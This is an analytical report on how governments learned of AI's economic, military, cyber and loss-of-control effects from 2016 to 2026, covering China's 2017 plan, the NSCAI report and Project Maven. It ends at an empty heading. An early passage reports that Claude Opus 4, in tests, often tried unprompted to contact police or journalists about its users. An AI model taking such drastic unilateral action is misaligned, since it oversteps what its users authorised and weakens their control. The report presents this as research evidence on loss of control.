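# How governments come to understand the strategic effects of advanced AI

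## What a strategic effect is, and how a government learns of one

A strategic effect of artificial intelligence (AI) is a change to a state's wealth, military strength, security or control over events that is large enough to alter national policy. Between 2016 and 2026, officials in the United States, Britain and China came to recognise four such effects: economic, military, cyber (the safety of computer networks) and loss of control (people becoming less able to control the machines they build). They did so at different speeds and on different kinds of evidence.

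The economic effect is a change in what a country produces and who earns from it. In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, an essay on AI politics, Anton Leicht imagines an early form of it in which big consulting and software firms hire somewhat fewer people in each new cohort, but no single month's change makes the news. The military effect is a change in what armed forces can do. Software that sorts surveillance footage, for instance, lets an army find targets faster than an opponent that relies on human analysts.

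The cyber effect is a shift in the balance between people who break into computer systems and people who defend them. In April 2025 the American AI company Anthropic reported that a user with limited technical skill had used its model Claude to build malware that would normally take more expertise. Egan, Michaels and Withers recount the case in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, their November 2025 study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research organisation.

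Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is very difficult or impossible. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 often tried to contact police or journalists about serious misconduct by its users when prompts encouraged it to take initiative. Nobody lost control of the model, but it took a drastic step on its own, which is a faint hint of how loss of control might begin.

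All four effects depend largely on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The models that meet this definition change every few months, which makes it awkward for lawmakers. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, instead defines frontier models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Compute is fairly easy to count, and it has risen together with capability for a decade. But Egan and colleagues observe that once a frontier model shows some ability, cheaper and freely downloadable models soon show it too. A model may therefore fall below the legal compute threshold and still have the abilities that worried lawmakers.

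### Six routes into government

Officials learn of a strategic effect from outside experts, company disclosures, the state's own tests, intelligence collection, incidents and official statistics. These sources are listed roughly from the earliest and least certain to the latest and most certain.

Outside experts can warn of an effect years before anyone can measure it, because they don't need a working system to do so. Their record on dates is poor, however. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, cites a review of 95 predictions about AI timelines in which experts did no better than anyone else. Forecasts also vary greatly with the question asked. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the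 full automation of labour.

On narrower questions, experts have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and an official who relied on their forecasts would have done the same. In 2022, a group of specialists and forecasters put the chance that an AI system would officially win gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad at between 2.3 and 8.6 percent, but a Google system won it. In another survey, most virologists expected no model to surpass a top virology team until after 2030. Egan and colleagues report that by 2025, OpenAI's o3 had matched top-tier virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

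Companies usually have the first hard evidence of a strategic effect. Egan and colleagues argue that the state is responsible for protecting national security, but a few private firms know the most about how AI models work and where they fail. Nuclear technology was different because government laboratories led its development. AI firms share only part of what they know with the government. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements that gave the US government's testing body access to models before release. The documents that Google and xAI issued with Gemini 2.5 and Grok 4 did not explicitly mention sharing information with the government.

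Disclosure can also harm a firm, so the firm with the most alarming finding has the strongest reason to withhold it. Anthropic drew criticism for publishing the Claude Opus 4 result, although later tests found similar behaviour in several rival models. One developer reportedly received legal advice against helping the government assess chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, because cooperation might bring liability or regulation.

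A state can check for itself by running capability evaluations, which are structured tests of a model's abilities, run before or after its release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs them in the United States, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) runs them in Britain. Government testers have knowledge that companies lack. Since early 2024, the US National Nuclear Security Administration has helped Anthropic assess nuclear risks from its models. Testing today's best model also shows what foreign and cheaper models will soon be able to do.

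But testers find only what they look for, and their tests become less useful over time. Sarma and colleagues note that within two years, the best models often score so high on leading benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions, that the tests no longer separate them. Test questions also leak into training data, which inflates the scores. Money is another constraint, as CAISI received between $10 million and $20 million in the 2025 fiscal year. The best-paid post in the budget line that covered it paid $164,000, while a job on OpenAI's evaluation team paid $200,000 to $370,000 plus equity.

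Disclosure and testing don't help much when a foreign laboratory keeps its best model to itself. A government then needs to collect intelligence, and the American AI Action Plan of July 2025 told agencies to "prioritize, collect, and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects". Spies may learn of a rival's system before its release, but problems tend to arise afterwards, inside their own government. Egan and colleagues cite the commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001, which concluded that the government already had the intelligence it needed to anticipate them but had left it in separate agencies. The same could happen with AI, since the engineer who could interpret a stolen technical detail may not have clearance to read it.

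Incidents are evidence of harm outside the laboratory. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) borrows from epidemiology to sort types of AI incident into six phases, each with its own remedies, from early-warning monitoring to mandatory reporting and audits. A type of incident can move back a phase when a safeguard stops working. The scheme works only if someone recognises that AI contributed to the harm, and Leicht doubts that anyone will do so quickly. An AI-assisted break-in may look like the work of an unusually capable gang, and near misses seldom make the news.

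Official statistics on wages, employment and output measure the economic effect itself across a whole country, but they arrive late and reveal little about causes. Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues reported that AI tools raised the productivity of some workers, but they did not yet see an aggregate effect in the statistics. No comparable statistics exist for loss of control.

### Capability triggers and economic triggers

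Evidence arrives much sooner by some of these routes than by others, so a government has to decide which evidence to wait for. Sarma and colleagues recommend a different approach for each policy area. They argue that security policy should respond to demonstrated capabilities, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern once it exists, whether or not anyone sells it. Economic adjustment policies, such as retraining and unemployment insurance, can respond to observed effects like displaced workers and falling wages. Support for research and infrastructure should continue regardless of the forecasts.

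The reasoning is that a government may lose far more by meeting a dangerous capability unprepared than the money it would waste by building testing capacity too early. People usually assume that job losses will unfold over years, which leaves time to react.

Both halves have weak points. Officials can respond to a capability before release only if the developer lets them see it, which in the United States has depended largely on goodwill. They also can't tell from a test score alone whether a new ability favours attackers, because real attacks face practical obstacles that the test leaves out. Sarma and colleagues concede that retraining schemes and wider unemployment insurance take years of legislative work, so a government can use the economic trigger to decide when to start a programme only if it has already set the programme up. If AI quickly automated a broad range of office work, even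 a programme prepared in advance might fail, because displaced workers would have no comparable jobs to move to.

The same study warns against treating indicators as trip wires. AI systems have passed professional examinations and exhausted benchmarks that were meant to last, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. The study also recommends concrete triggers, such as the point at which AI systems automate more than half of AI research. The two pieces of advice are compatible if a trigger requires officials to reassess but does not dictate their response. Language models were the study's primary drafters, with human direction and fact-checking, which is a reason to judge the split on its logic and give it little further authority.

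### How intelligence bodies express doubt

Much of what reaches a minister is a judgement about something uncertain. Intelligence bodies express such judgements in estimative language, a fixed set of probability words, each tied to a numerical range. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the British scale, the Probability Yardstick.

| Term | Approximate probability |
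|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0 to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10 to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25 to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40 to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55 to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80 to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95 to just under 100% |

Analysts use words rather than numbers because few of their judgements rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55 percent would look more exact than it is. The scale also discourages sentences such as "if this happened, that might follow", which commit the writer to nothing. A lay reader can easily misjudge "realistic possibility", which sounds open-ended but means slightly less likely than not. No term covers an even chance, so the analyst has to choose between more likely than not and less likely than not.

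British analysts attach a separate confidence rating of high, moderate or low. Probability describes how likely a statement is to be true, while confidence describes how sound and stable the grounds for that estimate are, given the information, the rigour of the analysis and the volatility of the subject. An analyst can therefore call something highly likely with low confidence, and the speed of change in AI makes such judgements more likely. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* also require analysts to separate judgements that rely on information from those that rely only on assumptions. Because the probability terms are fixed, readers can use them to trace changes in official belief. If a yearly forecast of AI-enabled hacking moves from "realistic possibility" to "likely", readers can tell that the official view has changed and in which year.

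### Gradual learning and sudden shocks

One school of political science attributes such changes to slow learning. Hall (1993) drew on Hugh Heclo's study of social policy in Britain and Sweden, which described policy-making as "a form of collective puzzlement on society's behalf". In this view, officials absorb experience and new information, then adjust what they do. Hall distinguished three degrees of change, which *Learning in Political Analysis* (2023) summarises. First-order change works with the instruments a government already has, second-order change introduces new ones, and third-order change reorders its goals. In AI policy, increasing a testing body's budget would be first-order change, creating the body would be second-order, and deciding to put security ahead of growth would be third-order. Learning does not always improve policy. In a footnote that Hudson reproduces in *Social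 Learning*, Hall compares governments to children, who can pick up bad habits.

The other school emphasises shocks. In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon described policymaking as three streams: problems that compete for attention, policies proposed as solutions, and politics, which includes elections and the national mood. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces the idea to the "garbage can" model of organisations, in which problems and solutions exist independently and combine unpredictably. When the streams meet, a window for new policy opens. Kingdon thought that indicators alone often fail to open it, and that it may take a crisis, which he called a focusing event, to draw enough attention to a problem.

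Thomas Birkland gave the term a stricter definition in *After Disaster*, a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defined a potential focusing event as sudden and relatively rare, according to DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) in *During Disaster*. It harms a particular place or community, or reveals that such harm is possible, and policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same moment. He included the word "potential" because nobody can know in advance whether an event will change policy. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings in America draw wide attention but seldom lead to legislation. Outcomes differ partly because interest groups compete over what an event means. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that these groups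 often actively try to expand or contain the issue.

The two accounts overlap. DeLeo and colleagues studied the American response to COVID-19. The pandemic was neither sudden nor a surprise to experts, but it still took over Congress's agenda. They conclude that indicators and events lie on a continuum, and that figures that rise fast enough can have the same effect as a sudden event. On this continuum, AI's effect on jobs would probably be near the slow end and a crippling cyberattack near the sudden end. DeLeo and colleagues also caution that a new law does not prove that a government has learned anything, since many laws only give more money to existing programmes.

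Many people in AI policy expect a shock of this kind to bring governments round to their view, and Leicht thinks they rely on it too much. His example is the Maginot Line. France took German rhetoric in the 1930s as a warning and hurried to complete its border fortifications, but they were the wrong defence, and in 1940 German motorised forces went around them through the Ardennes.

He argues that, with AI, the shock may never come in a useful form. Safeguards may stop minor misuse, so that the first visible harm comes from a determined, well-equipped group and is already very large. If a shock does come, people may not connect it with AI in time. Governments would respond to an AI-assisted cyberattack with stricter rules for infrastructure operators and not regulate the models, and investigators might trace an engineered disease to AI only after public interest had faded. Or the event may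 concern something marginal, such as a faked video that panics a stock market, and bring in new politicians and lobbyists with other priorities. He suspects that the first shock matters most, because people's positions are harder to change afterwards.

Nuclear power gives Leicht's worry some support. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 killed nobody, but Egan and colleagues point out that after it and the far worse one at Chernobyl, American approvals for new reactors stopped for more than 30 years. Leicht's claim about the first shock has weaker support. DeLeo and colleagues cite research finding that single events tend not to create opportunities for policy change, while experience built up over several events does. If AI follows that pattern, a government that misreads its first shock may get another chance. His remedy, investigators who can establish AI's role in a harm while people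 are still paying attention, makes sense either way.

### Named, measured, acted on

Three dates make it possible to compare how quickly governments learned of an effect. An effect is named when it first appears in an official document, measured when a government first measures it or has it measured, and acted on when the first binding measure comes into force.

In March 2024 the interior ministry of Norvia, an invented country, publishes its yearly threat paper, which includes one sentence about criminals who might use AI to break into hospital networks. This is the first date for the cyber effect, when the government names it. The second date, when the government measures the effect, is June 2025, when a state laboratory tests five models on a copy of a hospital network and two get in. In September the health minister announces a voluntary code for software suppliers, which does not count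 as action because it binds nobody. In November a gang shuts down nine hospitals, and in February 2026 the government acts, with a law that requires every hospital to keep offline backups. Norvia took fifteen months to get from naming the effect to measuring it and eight more to act. The new law does not cover AI models, much as Leicht would predict, so the third date means little without a note of what the measure covers. The order can also vary, because a government that legislates in response to a warning acts before it measures.

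These dates come from public documents, which are an incomplete record. An agency may have named or measured an effect in classified work years before outsiders could tell. Even unclassified papers appear some time after officials have formed the views in them, because drafts need clearance and yearly assessments come out on a fixed schedule.

Officials also write and speak to influence their audience. At the United Nations in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy, warned that improper use of AI could erode deterrence and that broad overregulation would raise the danger of tyranny. Egan and colleagues quote both remarks. They are good evidence of what the administration wanted foreign governments to hear, but weaker evidence of what it believed. The same difficulty arises when a ministry stresses a threat while asking for money.

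A government is also many agencies. In the United States, the model testers work in the Commerce Department and the nuclear specialists in the Energy Department, while the intelligence agencies keep files that few people in either department can open. One office may identify an effect that another doubts and a third has never considered. The first date is when any office first wrote the effect down, which can be years before anyone with the power to act was persuaded.

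## AlphaGo, China's 2017 plan and the American response, 2016 to 2021

In 2016, American officials saw AI mainly as a domestic issue involving research, regulation and jobs. By March 2021, a commission that Congress had set up was warning that China could soon overtake the United States in AI and asking for tens of billions of dollars to prevent it.

### The White House view in October 2016

The earlier view is clearest in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a White House report written after five public workshops and 161 responses to a request for comment. The report distinguished narrow AI, which handles one kind of task such as translation, from general AI, a hypothetical system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. It concluded that general AI would not arrive "for at least decades"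 and that worries about superintelligent machines should have "little impact on current policy".

They also argued that the government should adopt almost the same near-term policies whether or not the fears were justified. Dealing with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems and funding research on more capable ones would also help it prepare for the larger risks. Even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had warned about loss of control for years, called the outcome "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016).

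The estimate of when human-level machines would arrive had weaker support. The covering letter called them "very unlikely" within 20 years, or before 2036. But the report also cites a survey in which half of the AI researchers thought general AI at least 50 percent likely by 2040. The two views are hard to reconcile unless nearly all the progress comes between 2036 and 2040. Officials regarded the survey as highly uncertain, and they had some reason to. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would beat people at chess within a decade, but it took forty years.

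Officials also asked researchers how a government could tell that general AI was approaching. Some researchers suggested a robot that cleans a house as well as a person does. Others suggested a single method that replaces several separate ones, or a model that learns to translate English into Spanish and then learns Chinese and French much faster. Within a few years, large language models did much of what the last two signs describe, so an official watching only for the housecleaning robot would have missed this progress.

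The report touches on all four strategic effects but does not focus on rivalry between states. It recommends that the government monitor AI in other countries to get early warning of important changes. It also lists six countries with which the United States had discussed AI bilaterally, and China is not one of them.

A companion document, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, counted academic articles that mentioned deep learning, the method behind most of the recent progress in AI. A database search on August 30, 2016 showed that the number of these articles had risen sixfold between 2013 and 2015. China had overtaken the United States in the number published, even when counting only articles cited at least once. This was an early official measurement of national rank in AI, but the plan treats it mainly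 as a sign that research had become global.

### AlphaGo and China's plan

Go is an ancient Chinese board game that computers had long struggled to play well. According to CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a primer for policymakers, Go has about 10^170 possible positions, compared with 10^40 to 10^50 for chess, so a machine can't win by calculating every line of play. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, trained its program AlphaGo on 30 million human moves and then had it play against itself. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean champion, four games to one. In May 2017, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen, it beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world, three games to none.

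That July, China's cabinet, the State Council, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by a group of specialists on Chinese technology policy, gives the plan's targets in three steps.

| Year | Position China should reach | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with advanced countries | over 150 billion RMB | over 1 trillion RMB |
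| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and applications | over 400 billion RMB | over 5 trillion RMB |
| 2030 | World's primary AI innovation centre | over 1 trillion RMB | over 10 trillion RMB |

The target for the core industry rises from about $22 billion to about $150 billion at 2017 exchange rates. The State Council called AI a "new focus of international competition" and tied it to national security as well as growth. It also admitted that China lagged in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. American export controls targeted high-end chips in 2022. One of the State Council's goals for 2025 was to be able to assess and control AI's safety, which Chinese officials later said much more about.

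The plan set goals for the whole government, which ministries then had to turn into programmes. That December, the industry ministry issued its own action plan for 2018 to 2020, which appears in DigiChina's *Translation*. The state was also following China's technology giants, which had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets, as Triolo and Goodrich (2018) point out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*.

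### Was it a Sputnik moment?

In 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and the shock led the United States to create a space agency and spend far more on science. In his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google China, popularised the idea that AlphaGo had the same effect on China.

The timing gives the idea some support. An American company's program beat the best Chinese player at a Chinese game, in China, and the 2017 plan appeared less than two months later. Official language also shows that AI had become more important to the government. In May 2016 the government had issued a three-year AI plan, available in English as CSET's *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*. Its stated purpose was to support new businesses and find new sources of economic growth. Fourteen months later, the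 State Council wrote about national security and first-mover advantage.

But the same 2016 document is the best evidence against the Sputnik story. It carried out a State Council guideline from 2015, before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, so the government was already committed to promoting AI. Ke Jie's defeat cannot have started work on the 2017 plan either. The State Council completed the text on July 8, only six weeks after the match, and officials could hardly have drafted and agreed a programme up to 2030 in that time. If a game of Go prompted the plan, it was the match against Lee Sedol.

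The plan's opening assessment suggests another cause. It does not mention Go, but it says that the major developed countries were issuing AI strategies and competing for talent. The White House had published two such documents nine months earlier, and Chinese officials may have learned as much from them as from AlphaGo.

AlphaGo therefore probably sped up and enlarged a programme that China would have had anyway. In Kingdon's terms, it was a focusing event for an existing policy. The Sputnik comparison exaggerates the break with earlier policy. It is hard to say how much AlphaGo added, since the Chinese government has not published its internal discussions.

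### The American response

American interest in AI as a security matter also began before the Chinese plan. The Pentagon started Project Maven, its programme to sort drone footage with AI, in April 2017. Greg Allen and Taniel Chan's study for Harvard's Belfer Center, *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, came out in mid-July, a few days before the State Council released its plan. They wrote it on behalf of Jason Matheny, who directed the intelligence agencies' research-funding body, according to Defense & Aerospace Report's *Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs* (2017). So at least one senior intelligence official wanted advice on AI before China published its targets.

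Allen and Chan compared AI with nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biotech, four earlier technologies that changed warfare. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large state programmes, so a few governments could hope to control them. Aircraft have civilian as well as military uses. Hacking tools are easy to copy, and biotechnology developed largely in civilian laboratories. AI resembles cyber and biotech in that private firms can develop it and software spreads easily, so nuclear controls are a poor model for controlling it.

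From these cases they derived three goals: to preserve American technological leadership, to support peaceful and commercial use, and to reduce the risk of catastrophe. The goals can conflict. A government that restricts a technology to keep its lead may hurt the firms that created the lead, and one that hurries to stay ahead may neglect safety.

Comparing AI to weapons may mislead. CNAS's *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) instead likens it to electricity or the combustion engine. Electricity has no equivalent to a count of enemy warheads, because its military value came from everything that factories and armies did with it. In this view, a country gains more from using AI widely and well than from inventing it first.

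Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in the defence act for fiscal year 2019, which became law in August 2018. Members of Congress and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose its 15 members, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. NSCAI's *The Final Report* describes the commission's task as recommending ways to develop AI for the country's security and defence needs.

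The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence delivered its 756-page report on March 1, 2021. Its main finding was that the United States was "not prepared to defend or compete" with China in AI (The War Zone, *U.S. 'Not Prepared To Defend Or Compete' With China On AI*, 2021). The commission thought that China could soon replace the United States as the world's leader. It called China an "AI peer" and demanded that America win the competition (The Washington Times, 2021). VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* adds the claim that no other country had challenged American technological dominance in this way since the Second World War.

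The government was spending about $1 billion a year on civilian AI research, according to Research Professional News' *Academics, industry and officials say $1bn annual public funding should be $32bn*. The commissioners wanted it to double that sum every year for five years, to $32 billion in 2026, with part of the money going through a new National Technology Foundation. They also wanted the Pentagon to spend $8 billion a year on AI research by 2025, the American Institute of Physics reported. The two figures add up to the $40 billion that the commissioners called a "modest down payment".

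The target comes from doubling the budget five times, so it conveys urgency better than it estimates need. The chairman was also a technology executive, likely to favour spending on technology, which is another reason for caution. The finding about China may still be right, but the people who made it were also arguing for more funding.

The commissioners paid less attention to cyber and control risks than to the country's rank in AI. They treated AI-assisted hacking as part of the rivalry, discussing it among the emerging threats from adversaries. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) covers questions of control under two headings, one on autonomous weapons and the risks of AI-enabled warfare, and the other on "justified confidence" in AI systems. That phrase, which White House officials had used in 2016, refers to the engineering problem of whether users have good enough evidence that a system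 will work as intended. Official thinking about AI systems that escape human control altogether had changed little since 2016, and none of the final report's 16 chapters was about them.

### What the indicators missed

Officials judged national rank mostly by papers, patents, talent and investment. The White House had some grounds for relying on papers and patents, since its 2016 report cites research that found trends in both were good predictors of new technology. By contrast, a large review had found that forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips.

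Counts of papers depended heavily on the search terms and field that officials chose. The American count included any article that mentioned deep learning, whether it introduced a new method or applied an old one to photographs of crops. Even a stricter version included any such article that had been cited at least once. The American figures put China ahead in deep learning, but the State Council claimed only second place for China in AI papers and patents generally. Neither count showed who had produced the few most important results.

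Patent counts had a similar problem because officials found patents by searching for the same words. A patent shows that someone has claimed an invention, but the invention may never become a useful product. Firms may also keep their best methods secret or publish them freely, and a patent count misses these methods.

AI workers were harder to count. The White House report gives women's share of computer science graduates (18 percent) and of participants at a leading AI conference (13.7 percent), but it gives no total for the AI workforce and recommends a study of the supply of AI workers. The State Council wrote that China had far fewer top specialists than it needed. Even an accurate count would have been a poor measure of national strength, because a researcher who trains in Beijing may spend her career at a company in California.

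Investment figures measured how much was spent on AI but not what the spending achieved. American agencies spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, and venture capital for AI start-ups quadrupled between 2013 and 2014. These sums left out classified work and the internal budgets of companies like Google, which had paid for AlphaGo. China's totals depended on which firms officials counted. Its targets for "related industries" were about seven to twelve times those for the core industry, so officials could move closer to a target by classifying more firms as related.

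All four indicators measured a country's broad strength in research and industry. They could not show that a few companies would pull ahead by training much larger models. In 2018, the CNAS primer listed computing resources, data and talent among the new sources of national power, but the main official measures for ranking countries did not include training compute. White House officials had also warned in 2016 that competition might make commercial laboratories more secretive and their progress harder to follow.

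### Does talk of a race create one?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the language of rivalry is dangerous even if no race exists, because a government that believes it is behind may take fewer precautions and refuse to cooperate. If its rival reacts the same way, the two end up in a real race. Developers would then have reason to neglect safety, and winning could give one group too much power.

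There is some evidence for this feedback. The State Council justified its plan partly by citing other countries' strategies, and the American commission later cited China's plans in support of its requests. Between the two, in 2017, Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and American writers on AI often repeated the remark. Each statement gave officials in other countries another reason to ask for money.

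The usual reply is that the rivalry comes from the technology's value rather than from how people describe it. Allen made this case when Simonite interviewed him for *AI Could Revolutionize War as much as Nukes* (2017). In 1899 the great powers agreed at The Hague to ban the military use of aircraft, but they let the ban lapse after five years and soon used aircraft in the First World War. "Some technologies are so powerful as to be irresistible," Allen said. He and Chan also held that governments can manage an arms race that they cannot avoid.

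The documents from 2016 and 2017 support part of each argument. American officials wrote about leadership in 2016 but also recommended cooperation, and China still adopted a plan to overtake everyone. Milder language in Washington would probably not have prevented that. But the aircraft example shows only that one ban failed, not how much faster or less carefully governments act when they believe they are losing. The commission's request for five successive doublings suggests that this belief has a considerable effect, at least on budgets.

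### Three dates for economic and technological rivalry

| | Named | Measured | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | October 2016 | August 2016 | August 2018 |
| China | July 2017 | By July 2017 | July 2017 |

The United States measured AI research before acting on it. Officials counted deep-learning papers in August 2016 and published the result in October, in the same pair of documents that recommended watching other countries' progress. The government first acted through the defence act that created the commission. The commission could only give advice, but the act also tightened the screening of foreign investment in American technology. That screening was not specific to AI. The first major binding measure aimed at China's AI capability was the chip controls of October 2022.

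All three dates for China are based on the State Council's 2017 plan. Chinese officials had promoted AI for economic growth since at least May 2016, but the plan made international competition an explicit reason to promote it. The plan claimed that China ranked second in papers and patents, so someone had compared countries by then, though it is unclear when. Because the plan was an instruction to the bureaucracy and not a law, it counts as binding only on the government.

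## Military AI, from Project Maven to use in combat

In 2017, while civilian officials were comparing American and Chinese research, the Pentagon began to use AI in military operations. It did so because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch.

### Project Maven

On April 26, 2017, Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defence, created the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, known as Project Maven. In the founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), he wrote that the armed forces needed AI to "maintain advantages over increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". Breaking Defense (2017) reported that the team had a more modest first task, sorting drone footage. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led the project, said that hiring another 1,000 analysts was neither realistic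 nor feasible, according to Trajectory's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017).

The software learned from footage in which people had labelled the objects, then marked similar objects in new footage for an analyst to check. An early account by the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, describes 38 classes of object, chosen mainly for the fight against Islamic State. Drew Cukor, an officer on the project, described an algorithm as about 75 lines of code inside a larger container of software and hardware. The military also needed labelled footage, suitable computers and analysts willing to use the results.

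Maven began with six people, and within months its software was in use against Islamic State. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists called its success "frankly incredible" and reported strong praise from intelligence staff. Praise from users is a reason to continue a project, but it doesn't show how many objects the software missed or whether commanders made better decisions.

Better evidence came from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which tested a later version, the Maven Smart System, in a series of exercises. Emelia Probasco described them in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study for the Georgetown research centre CSET. The corps reported that about 20 people could match the output of a targeting cell that had needed about 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. However, the corps was judging its own work, and in an exercise nobody jams the network or hides from the drones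 as a real enemy would.

By 2024 Maven had moved from sorting video to supporting air strikes. The Pentagon credits it with helping to find targets in Iraq, Syria and Yemen, according to *Project Maven*, an encyclopaedia entry copied on Kris Yotam's wiki. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, confirmed part of this to Bloomberg that February and said that people checked every target the software proposed. She also said that when her command tried software that recommended weapons and the order of attack, it often did worse than human planners. Officials had therefore learned that AI was much better at finding targets than at planning how to attack them.

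Governments also learned that they depended on companies that could stop working with them. Google let its Project Maven contract lapse after thousands of its employees protested in 2018. The Pentagon found other suppliers, but the question of who decides how the military may use a company's AI came up again in 2026.

### From common tools to speed

The Pentagon wrote its first AI strategy in 2018. The Department of Defense's *DOD Unveils Its Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2019) announced the release of a summary on February 12, 2019, the day after a White House order on AI. The Pentagon worried most that Chinese and Russian investment in military AI would erode American advantages. It assigned a new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to turn small projects like Maven into tools for the whole department. It also promised leadership in military ethics and AI safety but left most of the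 detail to later policy.

In January 2023, the Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. The directive aims to reduce the risk that weapons fail or attack the wrong target. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and they must test weapons under realistic conditions. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Exemptions include supervised defences against incoming missiles. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot, though many people believe it does.

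In October 2024 President Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI, which shifted attention from weapons to frontier models. His officials saw these models as a source of national power and wanted the military and intelligence agencies to adopt them faster. They also told the government's AI testing body to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before release, to check for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and autonomous malicious behaviour. A companion framework barred agencies from using AI to remove human control over a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

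Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, shifted the emphasis to speed in an AI strategy issued on January 9, 2026 (Department of War, 2026). He called military AI a race, told every part of the armed forces to become "AI-first", and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what its users intend, so Hegseth was accepting some unreliability in order to move faster.

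He ordered seven projects, each with one accountable leader and a first demonstration due within six months. One develops AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) for work ranging from campaign planning to the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Another is meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". A third, GenAI.mil, offers commercial models to three million military and civilian staff. The department must be able to install new models within 30 days of their public release, and contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use".

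Hegseth also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is a departmental policy, so the board could in principle waive its reviews, although the strategy does not mention the directive. Even if the board never does, a programme manager whose superiors rank projects by speed has less reason to ask for another month of testing.

### Evidence from Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

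In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. Software that recognises a target lets a drone finish its attack after losing the signal. In a 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. The use of such drones is well documented, but the success rates are less certain because they depend largely on Ukrainian accounts and vary with the weather, the target and the enemy's jamming.

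American officials concluded from the war in Ukraine that they needed cheap autonomous weapons in large numbers. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defence, announced the Replicator programme, which was to field thousands of them within two years. By the deadline it had reportedly delivered only hundreds.

The Israeli army has acknowledged that it used a system called the Gospel in Gaza to produce targets quickly. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported in *+972 Magazine* that a second system, Lavender, had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants and that officers sometimes spent only about 20 seconds checking a target. The army denied that it used AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-check information. Neither account establishes how well people reviewed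 the results. That matters more than whether the software counts as AI, because an army that finds targets faster than its officers can check them gains speed partly by reducing scrutiny.

The public evidence on the 2026 war with Iran is thinner. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support its operations. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites an Al Jazeera report that the military had also used Claude in the January operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Neither report shows what Claude did or whether the operations would have gone differently without it. The reported use in Iran is still significant because it continued after the Pentagon had fallen out with the company.

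### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

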